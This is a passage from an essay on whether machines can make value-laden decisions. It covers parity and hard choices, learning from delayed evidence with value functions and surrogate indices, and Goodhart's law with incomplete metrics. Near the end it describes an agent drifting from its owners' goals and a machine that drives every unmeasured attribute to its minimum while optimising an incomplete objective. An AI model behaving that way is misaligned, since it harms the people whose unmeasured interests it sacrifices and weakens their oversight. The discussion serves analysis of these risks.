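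An agent with several scoring models could have the same flaw. If each model is a weighted sum and the agent considers only the plan each model ranks first, it will never consider (4, 4), even with a hundred models that all use different weights. Comparing plans two at a time avoids this. With *w* at 0.3, (4, 4) beats (10, 0) by 4 to 3, and with *w* at 0.7 it beats (0, 10) by the same score. Neither rival beats (4, 4) under both weights, so it remains an option.

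### Handing the hard choices to people

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that designers build machines to recognize when options are on a par and pass those choices to people. Chang accepts that machines will make many decisions on people's behalf, and wants them to flag as hard the same choices that people find hard.

A machine could choose by flipping a coin. Chang allows this when the options are uncertain, incomparable or vague, but says that the relation between two options on a par never by itself makes a coin flip acceptable. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, people commit or drift instead. Someone torn between Tom, Dick and Harry can commit to a life with Harry and thereby make him the best partner for them. If they drift into living with Harry, he remains on a par with the other two. If commitment does create value, a machine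 could not stand in for it even by perfectly predicting that the person would commit to Harry, because Harry isn't the best choice until the person commits.

The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project, led by Chang, to test this with simplified models. In its hiring example, software flags a hard choice between candidates and prompts the hiring committee to say what matters most. The committee's answer decides the case and changes how the algorithm treats later candidates.

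Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that AI neither can nor should resolve hard choices. The main example is fairness in hiring software. Researchers have proposed more than 20 mathematical definitions of fairness, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three attractive conditions can't in general all hold at once. Goodman concludes from this that some definitions are on a par and that people must commit to one. But the proof shows only that designers generally can't satisfy all three conditions. One definition could still be better than another for hiring, and to rule that out Goodman would need something like the $1,000 test. Goodman relies instead on the idea that people can reasonably dispute the meaning of fairness forever, which is plausible but doesn't show that the definitions are on a par.

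### Identifying a hard choice and resolving it

Wang agrees that hard choices are a problem for AI but argues that Chang and Goodman don't look closely at how particular systems work. Wang calls two options incommensurable whenever neither is better and they aren't equal, which is broader than Chang's use of the word. Wang separates two problems.

The identification problem is that today's agents can't identify which choices are hard. An agent that maximizes a single score can't identify any, because its scores always produce a winner or a tie. The main alternative, Pareto optimization, lists every option that can't be improved on one goal without a loss on another. Two options can both be on that list even when the choice between them is easy. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would both be listed, because only the second option provides any cake.

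Records of choices also don't show how people made them. Someone who went to Lisbon rather than Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and reasoned their way to a preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that AI developers generally make people state a preference between two answers and don't let them say that the two can't be compared. Wang doubts that adding this option would help much, because most people would struggle to tell a hard choice from a tie or from uncertainty.

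This diagnosis fits a car's path planner better than it fits a language model, which can readily describe a choice as hard. Wang replies that a language model only plays the part of a decision-maker by predicting words. That is less persuasive when the model is an agent that can spend a company's money by predicting words. Wang also thinks that training a model to label the choices people find hard is possible in theory but not in practice. The paper reports no experiment on this, but researchers could run one by offering a model the same pair of options with and without a small improvement to one of them. This would at least separate hard choices from ties, as it would for a person.

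The resolution problem would remain even if an agent could spot hard choices. For Wang, an agent resolves a hard choice by deliberating its way from no preference to a preference, without learning new facts. The standard example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. In deciding what mattered more to him, he would also decide what kind of person to be. Wang takes it as a fact that no AI agent can revise its own goals in a comparable way, because even self-modifying systems follow learning rules that people designed for people's purposes. But that reason mainly concerns whose purposes the process serves. People didn't design their own brains or upbringing either, and Wang counts their deliberation as real.

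### Deciding what mathematics is for

Mathematicians now face a version of this question. AI has proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis and other famous conjectures, so a difficult proof no longer shows that someone has done something important. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) urges mathematicians to ask "What do I will to happen?" instead of asking what will happen to their field.

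Braverman, who works at Princeton, argues that most theorems have no direct practical use and matter only because people value them. Mathematicians used to be able to avoid saying what they valued, because solving a notoriously hard problem was enough to show that the work was worthwhile. Now they have to decide openly which questions are worth pursuing, and revise those decisions as proofs become easier to produce. Braverman compares this to appraisers lowering the price of gold on the day someone invents alchemy, which nobody would call cheating. AI can help explore and evaluate questions, but it "cannot decide what matters to *us*".

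Read narrowly, that is close to true by definition. If a theorem matters because mathematicians care about it, only their caring can make it matter. A machine might still predict what they will come to care about, or suggest questions they then adopt. Braverman doesn't deny this, and says outright that mathematicians aren't in a race to propose better questions than AI. The essay is about who should decide what matters, and gives no reason to expect a machine to choose dull problems.

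Braverman's essay also gives the will a bigger role than Chang does. For Chang, commitment plays a role when a person's other reasons leave the options on a par. Braverman treats the significance of nearly all pure mathematics as something people assign, which creates a problem when they assign it differently. Some mathematicians want understanding, some want a competitive sport and some want applications, and Braverman leaves the community to work out the mix.

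### Ignorance and vagueness

Some philosophers reply to Chang that either one career is better or the two are exactly equal, but nobody can tell which. Ignorance can produce the same pattern of judgments. Suppose two parcels feel about equally heavy to someone. She slips a coin into the first, making it heavier than it was, but still can't tell whether it is heavier than the second. The parcels still either weigh the same or differ in weight, even though she can't tell which.

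Chang answers with cases where the person choosing can't be ignorant of how the options compare. Someone who has just tasted a coffee and a tea knows which tastes better to them, if either does. They may find that neither does, and that a slightly more fragrant tea wouldn't change that. When Jeff McMahan objected that the memory of the first drink fades before the second, Chang switched to the example of two dresses hanging side by side.

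That answer works well for tastes, but people don't have the same authority over which career is better. Here Chang relies on careful judgment. A philosophy department's hiring committee might read everything two candidates have written, argue about it at length and conclude that neither has shown more talent. The members would think they had positive evidence that neither was better, rather than feeling unsure. Their judgment would partly support parity, although a committee can be confident and still miss a small difference.

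If some values only seem impossible to put on one scale because we don't know the correct weight, then that weight exists, and a single objective function could in principle include it. This would answer the argument, but it wouldn't help anyone find the weight.

John Broome offers a different explanation, vagueness, first in *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997). Just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, there may be no exact salary at which a career in law becomes better than one in philosophy. In *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, Broome observes that two colors may not seem equally red even though neither seems redder than the other, and nobody thinks this reveals a deep fact about value.

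Philosophers haven't settled the matter. Broome's early argument against incomparability depends on what Broome calls the collapsing principle. Roughly, if it is false that philosophy is better than law, but not false that law is better than philosophy, then law is better. *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004) calls that principle dubious, and Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, presents a formal model that allows for both vagueness and incommensurability. Broome's later paper gives two general arguments, which Broome describes as inconclusive. On the other side, Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the argument from a line of sculptors running from Michelangelo to Talentlessi persuades people only because "comparable" is vague.

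Chang rejects vagueness as an explanation of hard choices mainly because people may settle a vague case by arbitrarily stipulating where the line falls, but may not settle a hard choice that way. This argument seems hasty. The exact moment of death is vague, and surgeons waiting to remove organs need a line, but no legislature would draw it by flipping a coin. High stakes may be enough to explain why coin flips feel wrong. Wang, who also takes hard choices to be real, thinks it is perfectly appropriate to pick arbitrarily between Lisbon and Barcelona.

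Appealing to vagueness does little to solve the problem for automation. Each way of making "better" precise gives a different objective function, so someone again faces a set of functions and must either pick one or leave some comparisons unsettled. But vagueness does make the choice easier to defend. If every figure from $6,000 to $15,000 is an acceptable way of making the cost of an outage precise, a company that uses $11,000 in its software has made no mistake.

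### Picking, deferring and committing

Software can narrow down options without ranking them all on one scale. In a study that Wang describes, Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States. They recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions and the distance that organs traveled, identified the policies that no other policy beat on every measure, and left the choice among them to policymakers. This doesn't automate the judgment, because people still have to choose from the shortlist. The shortlist also grows quickly with the number of goals. If 100 options have random, unrelated scores, about 5 of them remain on average when there are two goals, and about 14 when there are three.

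People have no formula for hard choices either. If neither career is better, a machine that picks law hasn't picked wrongly, and someone who saw only the decision couldn't tell it from a person's. This reply answers part of the argument, because parity gives no reason to think that a machine's hard choices would turn out worse than a person's.

Chang would answer that people can commit to an option, whereas a machine merely picks one. Commitment is useful in practice. Someone who treats each hard choice separately could give up the legal career with the raise for philosophy, and later give up philosophy for the legal career without the raise. Each swap is permissible, but together they cost $1,000. A person who has committed to philosophy won't make the second swap. But designers could give software the same protection by having it store its earlier choices or raise the weight on whatever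 it chose. People seem to do something similar without much reflection, since Goodman cites a study in which even infants' preferences shifted after they made a choice. Whether a machine's new weight counts as a commitment depends on whether someone has authorized the machine to make commitments on their behalf.

A machine can also defer hard choices to people, as Chang recommends. That deals with the identification problem if the machine can spot hard choices, and makes the resolution problem less pressing because people make those choices. But deferring is slow, and Wang notes that a car that returned every hard choice to its driver would be useless and dangerous. For fast decisions, people would have to choose a rule beforehand or let the machine pick.

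The remaining possibility is to let the machine commit to one priority over another. Companies already let managers make such commitments on their behalf, and the small-improvement argument does not rule out giving software the same power. The objections concern the risks of doing so and who should decide. Wang warns that an agent able to revise its own goals might drift from its owners' goals and become harder to interpret, and adds that people may want to reserve some trade-offs for themselves even if a machine could make them. Goodman calls it "unconscionable" to delegate choices in which people must decide what matters to them. Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, extend Chang's idea from one person to groups whose members have different interests and unequal power. They regard such choices as political and want the people affected to have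 a say in them. For example, a liver patient in a remote region could accept that the software had weighed distance against deaths as carefully as any committee, and still want the trade-off made by people accountable to her.

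## The case that effects arrive too late to learn from

Even after the software company from the introduction decides how much it cares about its customers' afternoons and its engineers' sleep, it still has to find out what each project leads to. The best evidence is whether customers renew, which the company learns 18 months after it chooses a project. Sceptics argue that neither a person nor a machine can learn much from evidence that comes so late.

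### What an 18-month delay costs

Delay limits how often a learner can try something, see the result and adjust. A programmer whose tests take a minute can do this hundreds of times in a working day. A team lead who picks a project every quarter and waits 18 months for each result makes six choices before the first result arrives. In ten years the lead will see about 35 results but have time for only six full rounds of choosing, waiting and using the result to choose again.

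By the time a result arrives, a lot else has happened too. A rival may have cut its prices, or a large customer may have gone bankrupt. Suppose such events make renewal revenue vary by about $2 million from one case to the next, and the better project adds $200,000. Statisticians would call this an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, the standard deviation being the typical size of the variation. Someone who wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, and accepts the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, needs about this many cases of each option:

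*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 16 / *d*²

If *d* is 0.1, that is about 1,600 cases of each option, or 3,200 decisions. At four decisions a year, collecting them would take 800 years.

Bigger effects are much easier to detect, because the formula squares *d*. Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation takes 128 decisions, or 32 years, and detecting an effect of a full standard deviation takes only eight years. A lead can therefore learn from experience that some kinds of project are disastrous. Evidence can also be useful before it is statistically significant. If one kind of project is better by 0.1 standard deviations, it will have the higher average about 62% of the time after 20 results for each kind. That is better than chance, but a lead who relies only on the record will still choose the wrong kind of project about 38% of the time.

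Late results are also hard to trace to any one choice. A customer who leaves after 18 months has been through six quarterly projects, and the company wants to know which of them drove the customer away. AI researchers call this problem credit assignment. If each project was either a feature or repairs, there are 64 possible histories. Statistical methods can separate the six effects if the choices varied independently and their effects add up. They can't if the company always followed a feature with repairs, since no customer experienced one without the other. Effects also don't always add up. For example, an outage may matter only to customers who rely on last year's new feature.

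### Kind and wicked environments

Psychologists have studied when people can learn from experience despite such problems. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein explored their disagreement about expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who could judge the state of a burning building at a glance and usually needed to consider only one plan. Kahneman had felt sure of his assessments of candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, even though the training school's statistics showed that these assessments predicted almost nothing.

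The two found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough that the cues people can observe predict what will happen, and the expert has had a long time to learn those cues, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Experts who make long-term political forecasts meet neither. Philip Tetlock followed such experts for years and found that they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the environment, arguing that history is too complex for anyone to forecast that far ahead.

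Many professionals, such as intelligence analysts and psychotherapists, may get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, while the feedback on their long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Kahneman thinks this makes them overconfident, because they carry the confidence they have earned on short-term questions over to long-term ones.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls learning environments kind when feedback is accurate and reliable. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, a 2015 blog post, gives his example of a meteorologist, who knows a lot about how weather develops and has plenty of current data. In a wicked environment, feedback is missing or misleading. Hogarth's best-known example is an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands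 between patients, and so infected them with the disease he had predicted.

The team lead's dashboard is wicked in this sense. Every new feature raises sign-ups within a week, so a lead could spend ten years growing more confident that features are the right choice. If the feedback were only delayed, the lead would remain uncertain, which is safer than unwarranted confidence.

### The same arithmetic for people

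No team lead has made 3,200 comparable decisions, so delay limits people as well as machines. If veterans choose better than beginners when the differences are small, they can't have learned this by counting renewals. They must have learned from faster feedback, such as an angry call the morning after an outage, or from colleagues who understood why customers leave.

Where the evidence is weak, machines may have an advantage. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula or other mechanical rule. The rule was more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no clear difference in the other 65. Formulas can detect weak patterns that people miss, and they apply those patterns the same way every time.

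These formulas, though, predicted outcomes that someone had already decided were important. Such formulas also need a reliable measure of the outcome, many similar cases, and conditions that stay much the same. Lending has all three, and Kahneman and Klein say that algorithms should replace loan officers' judgment. A company deciding whether to enter a new market may have none.

### Scoring a situation before the end

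A reinforcement learning system can learn before the final result arrives. A chess player can tell before checkmate that losing the queen was a mistake, because the position already looks bad. Similarly, a value function gives each intermediate situation, or state, a score that predicts the final result, and the system can learn from changes in that score.

*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject, illustrates this with someone driving home from work. A driver who expected a half-hour journey and is now stuck in traffic can revise the estimate on the spot, without waiting to get home. The rule for revising a score is

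*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *α* × [*r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the score of the state the learner has just left, *V*(*s*′) is the score of the state it has reached, and *r* is any reward received on the way. The learning rate *α* sets how much each experience changes *V*(*s*), and *γ* reduces the weight of later rewards.

Suppose the company scores customers by their chance of renewing. Contented customers score 0.80 and customers who have complained score 0.50. A contented customer suffers several outages and complains. No renewal has happened yet, so *r* is 0. With *α* at 0.1 and *γ* at 1, the new score for contented customers is

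0.80 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.50 − 0.80) = 0.77

Perhaps 17 months before this customer decides whether to renew, the company has learned that contented customers are slightly less likely to stay than it thought. It can also compare projects by the scores of the customers who experienced them.

However, the company could estimate the 0.50 and learn that complaints are a bad sign only after waiting to see earlier customers complain and then leave. A value function lets the company reuse what it learned from that long wait, but it can't remove the need for it.

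Even after the results arrive, a new value function can take a long time to learn from them. Suppose the company scores customers in each of the six quarters before renewal, all six scores start at zero, and every customer renews, so every score should be 1. With the same learning rate, the first customer's renewal raises the sixth-quarter score to 0.1 and leaves the others at zero. The second customer's renewal raises the fifth-quarter score to 0.01. The first-quarter score stays at zero until the sixth customer renews, and then rises to 0.000001. A computer can replay stored records thousands of times, so once the company has them, the slow learning adds computing time rather than years.

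The alternative is to wait for the end and credit every state with the final result, which AI researchers call the Monte Carlo method. This avoids the slow start, but each score then includes noise from everything that happened afterwards. *RUDDER* (2018) analyzes both problems and proposes training a network to predict the final result, then crediting each step with how much it changes the prediction. If a complaint lowers the predicted chance of renewal from 80% to 50%, that step loses 30 points, whatever the customer does later.

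All these methods depend on observable early differences. If customers behave identically for 17 months after either project, and then half of one group leaves, the company could not have learned of the difference any sooner, even with a value function.

### Many steps or many months

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was an early sign that long tasks would not stall AI progress as soon as seemed likely a few years ago. A stall had seemed likely because a system that receives one score at the end learns less per step as the number of steps grows. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason from a single rule-based reward. During training, its answers grew from a few hundred tokens, or fragments of words, to about ten thousand, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose too.

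One explanation is that learning depends on how well a system can judge its own partial work, how productively it explores, and how much further training can still change it, rather than on the length of the task. A model working on a proof can test a conjecture on an example, so it can tell whether it is making progress. The final reward only has to keep these judgments accurate. On this account, research taste improves more slowly because models spend most of their training predicting text that other people wrote, and seldom choose a project themselves and see how it turns out.

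This explanation is persuasive for delays measured in steps, but less so for delays measured in months. A computer can write ten thousand tokens in minutes, try the same problem a thousand times in parallel and check every answer, but it can't rerun the last 18 months with a different project. Even a model with a good internal judge of business plans would still need some renewals to show whether the judge was right, and letting the model choose its own projects wouldn't make them come sooner.

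### Estimating nine years from 18 months

Economists can estimate slow effects using surrogates, early measurements that stand in for a later outcome nobody can observe yet. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates. The method needs an experiment that recorded only the early measurements, and a second set of records, usually from other people, that contains both those measurements and the final outcome.

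Let *S* be the early measurements, *X* a person's characteristics before the experiment and *Y* the final outcome. The surrogate index is the average outcome in the second set of records for people with given values of *S* and *X*:

*μ*(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*]

Researchers calculate this index for everyone in the experiment. If the experiment is randomized, they estimate the long-run effect by subtracting the untreated group's average index from the treated group's. The index is in effect a value function fitted to records, since it scores an intermediate situation by its expected result.

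The simplest index is a weighted sum. Suppose the software company gives repairs to a random half of its customers, and after three months they have made 0.2 fewer complaints each, on average, than the other half and log in three more times a week. If, in older records, each complaint goes with a 10-point lower chance of renewal and each extra weekly log-in with a 1-point higher chance, the estimated effect on renewals is 0.2 × 10 + 3 × 1, or 5 percentage points.

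The estimate is correct under three assumptions. First, the treated and untreated groups must be alike apart from the treatment, after researchers adjust for the characteristics in *X*. Random assignment ensures this on average. Second, once researchers know *S* and *X*, knowing who was treated must not help them predict the final outcome. This assumption, called surrogacy, fails if repairs also lead to renewals in some way that complaints and log-ins don't capture. Third, the early measurements must predict the outcome equally well and in the same way for the people in both data sets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. Researchers can't test surrogacy or comparability with these two data sets alone.

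Athey and colleagues tried the method on a California program of the late 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, the program raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers set that result aside and tried to recover it from Riverside's early data and the records of 13,725 people in three other places. The estimates, in percentage points, depend on how many quarters of early data they used:

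| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index estimate of the nine-year effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The program's effect was large at first and then faded, so projecting the first six quarters forward would have given an estimate nearly twice the true figure. The surrogate index gave an estimate within 0.3 points of the true figure, seven and a half years before that figure was available.

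That is impressive, but the researchers could see that six quarters were enough only because they already knew the nine-year effect. Someone who stopped after two quarters would have estimated about half the true effect. The nine-year average also includes the first six quarters, which account for about 2 of the 6.4 points. When the researchers tested their assumptions on data they had set aside, surrogacy passed at six quarters but comparability failed, although the discrepancy was only about one percentage point.

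Without the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters of data are consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Athey and colleagues therefore want researchers to build a library of indices that have matched long-run results in several studies, so that they don't have to assume surrogacy without evidence each time.

### Two weeks instead of two months

Companies that run thousands of experiments a year have a use for such an index. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, examined 200 Netflix experiments that randomly assigned members to different versions of the company's recommendation software. They used each member's first 14 days of data to predict a 63-day average, then compared the conclusions with those from all 63 days.

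The conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. However, about 79% of the two-month results showed no statistically significant effect, so a rule that always predicted no effect would have matched them that often. The results for changes worth launching are more informative. Of those that looked worth launching after two weeks, 79% still did after two months. Relying on the early data would have caught 65% of all the changes worth launching and launched none that the two-month data showed to be significantly harmful.

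Two-week tests may be worthwhile even if they miss a third of the good ideas. Zhang and colleagues estimate that Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to make up the loss, and the shorter tests could allow up to four times as many. But 63 days is still a short time, and the average over that period includes the 14 days that the researchers used to predict it.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes*, a 2020 paper on a newspaper's discounts for subscribers, covers 18 months, the same span as the team lead's renewals. It used a surrogate index, which predicts long-term revenue from early data. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over the 18 months. Choosing discounts to maximize revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the newspaper's existing practice. The early data were useful only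 when a model used them to predict later revenue.

### Drugs that passed the early test

Patients who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The extra beats could plausibly cause these deaths, because they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping blood. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives.

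The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. In an early test, its doctors gave the drugs to 2,309 patients, and the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only those patients went on to the main trial, where the doctors randomly assigned each one to a drug or a placebo.

According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide (7.7%) died within an average of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on the placebo (Journal Watch, 1991).

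The extra beats did predict death in patients who weren't taking the drugs. A model trained on a million of their records would have learned this correctly and then recommended drugs that killed people. More records of the same kind would have made the model more confident without correcting it. The surrogacy assumption failed because the drugs also affected survival in some way that the count of extra beats didn't capture.

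Blood pressure is a surrogate that works. Ellenberg (1993) explains in *Surrogate endpoints* that trials had amply shown that lowering it reduces heart attacks and strokes, so a new blood-pressure drug had only to be shown to lower it. Both surrogates predicted harm in untreated patients and had a plausible mechanism, but for blood pressure, researchers had also lowered it in patients and waited to see whether fewer fell ill.

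A surrogate can also mislead when a hidden cause affects both the early measurement and the outcome. People with plenty of free time watch more television this week and are more likely to keep their subscriptions next year. A model that leaves out free time will overestimate what a company gains by getting everyone to watch more. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that engagement could then rise in the short term while subscriptions fall in the long term, a pattern statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

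### How often early signs point the wrong way

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions that 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities drew from their own experiments. Most thought that effects rarely change direction between the short and the long run, and that published accounts exaggerate the problem because reversals make better stories. The simplest surrogate for the long-run outcome a company wants is the early value of that same outcome, and it is often hard to improve on.

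Some reversals are well documented, though. Facebook removed some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. Like the team lead's choice, these cases set something that attracts people quickly against quality that they come to appreciate slowly.

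Sigerson and colleagues also admit that systematic public evidence on reversals is scarce. Companies usually run long experiments only for their most important changes and stop obviously bad ones early, so they have less evidence about how harm develops. Surrogates go out of date as products change, and one that works for notifications can be misleading for rankings. The specialists concluded that there is "simply no substitute" for a well-run long experiment, though even a few can show whether a surrogate is reliable. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, a 2025 paper, describes how Netflix used 123 past tests to check a new early metric before adopting it.

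Waiting for results is therefore less of an obstacle than having few cases. The heart-drug trial exposed a deadly mistake in only ten months because about 1,500 patients took part at the same time. The team lead would need 800 years to make 3,200 decisions at four a year. If 800 similar companies each made four such decisions a year, choosing at random, they would reach 3,200 in one year, and the last results would arrive 18 months later. The delay argument is strongest for choices that are rare and unlike one another, such as whether to merge with a rival or go to war, because there may never be 3,200 comparable cases.

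People also sometimes learn late what they value. A lead who thought it acceptable to wake engineers at three in the morning may change their mind after a year of doing it, even if every customer renews. A surrogate index trained on renewals would not capture that change, because it estimates only the outcome someone chose at the start.

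## The case that metrics leave out what matters

A company that can't wait 18 months for renewals could instead train a machine to increase weekly sign-ups. Sceptics object that a machine will optimise such a metric more thoroughly than a manager would, and will sacrifice whatever the metric omits.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the 1970s, several central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply, which had seemed fairly predictably related to spending and prices. In a recollection reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart describes how such relationships weakened after the shocks of 1973 and 1974. Some weakening was to be expected, but it seemed worst for the measures the authorities had targeted. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart joked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once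 someone puts pressure on it to control something.

People now usually state Goodhart's law more broadly, as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) argues that this rule covers several distinct kinds of failure.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how governments evaluate social programs, proposed a similar law in the same decade. The more people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it describes. His examples include police forces under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes. Officers could raise the figure by not recording some complaints, which made the statistic less accurate. They could also get a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries,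 including some the burglar probably hadn't committed, which made both the statistic and the justice system worse. Similarly, a Soviet nail factory would make only big nails if its target was their total weight, and only small ones if its target was the number of nails.

The weight of a factory's nails was a useful summary of its output until it became a target. Other metrics leave out something important from the start and can do harm even if nobody games them. Sign-ups, for example, never reflected the benefit of repairs.

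An analyst can often discover that a metric is incomplete by comparing it with the goal in existing records. That check won't show whether the metric will still track the goal once people try to improve the metric, because the records date from before anyone tried. Extra heartbeats passed this kind of check before the heart-drug trial because they predicted death in untreated patients.

### Health costs and health needs

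An incomplete metric can do a lot of harm even when nobody games it. One example is an algorithm that American health systems used for about 100 million people to help choose patients for programs that give extra care to people with complex needs. It ranked patients by how much their care would probably cost, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared the algorithm's scores with patients' actual health. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, they had records for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. Among the patients the algorithm classed as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, which means Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

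This happened because health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Healthcare Dive puts the difference at $1,801 a year. The algorithm could predict costs accurately for both groups and still underestimate how ill Black patients were, so more accurate cost predictions would not have solved the problem.

The researchers simulated a fairer selection to measure the effect on who got help. According to NIHCM, a health-care research foundation, they replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

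The researchers also tried changing what the algorithm predicted. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a fix. The new version combined predictions of a patient's costs and number of active chronic conditions. Chicago Booth says this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, while PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* gives 84%.

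The case supports the sceptics because cost looked like a good metric. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a 2026 paper, argues that cost would have passed the usual checks on a measure's validity. But the hospital's own records contained a better metric, and switching to it removed most of the bias. A machine could learn to find the sickest patients, but only after people had decided that the program was for them rather than for the most expensive patients.

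### A worker with two tasks

Employers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In the United States, people have argued for decades about whether to pay teachers more when their students' test scores rise. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure.

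Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when the critics are right. In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer chooses how much to pay for measured results. Suppose a teacher has two tasks, preparing students for tests and encouraging curiosity, and the school can measure only test results. If scores contain no luck, the best bonus for an extra hour's worth of test results is

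*bonus* = *v*₁ − *k* × *v*₂

Here *v*₁ is what an extra hour of test preparation is worth to the school, *v*₂ is what an extra hour on curiosity is worth, and *k* is how many hours the teacher takes from curiosity for each hour added to test preparation. The full formula also divides by a term that grows with the role of luck in the scores and with the teacher's dislike of risk. Dividing by this term brings the bonus closer to zero.

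Suppose *v*₁ is $30 and *v*₂ is $50. If test preparation takes nothing away from curiosity, the school should pay a bonus of $30. If each hour of preparation displaces 0.2 hours of work on curiosity (*k* = 0.2), the best bonus is $20. At 0.6 hours, the best bonus is zero, even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly. At 0.8 hours, it is −$10, so the school would do better to discourage test preparation. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, *k* is negative and the bonus should be more than $30.

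Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a builder renovating someone's house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and a job done without any care is worth nothing. The builder finds an hour spent on speed as tiring as an hour spent on care. Any bonus for finishing on time then makes the builder put all their effort into speed, so the owner should pay a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind risk at all.

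This works because the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus and to divide it as the owner asks. Whether a machine will do the same depends on how its developers made it. A system that learns only from reward has no incentive to be careful if care isn't rewarded. A language model learns from a lot of human writing before reward training, so it may write clear explanations or tidy code even when this isn't rewarded. Developers can preserve some of these habits by limiting how much reward training changes the model, much as an employer might keep a bonus small.

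Another solution is to split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks in another. A company could likewise let a machine optimize the measurable work and leave the rest to people. But this works only if the tasks can be separated. The team lead can't assign sign-ups to a machine and reliability to a colleague if both need the same engineers next quarter.

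### What happens to the goods a metric omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that competition for shared resources can make an incomplete objective function harmful. They consider a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective function includes only some of them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The person would like more of every attribute.
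2. Resources are limited, and lowering one attribute frees resources to raise another.
3. The machine keeps raising its objective function as far as it can.
4. If an omitted attribute is still above its lowest possible level, the machine can lower it and use the freed resources to score higher.
5. So if the machine eventually settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level.

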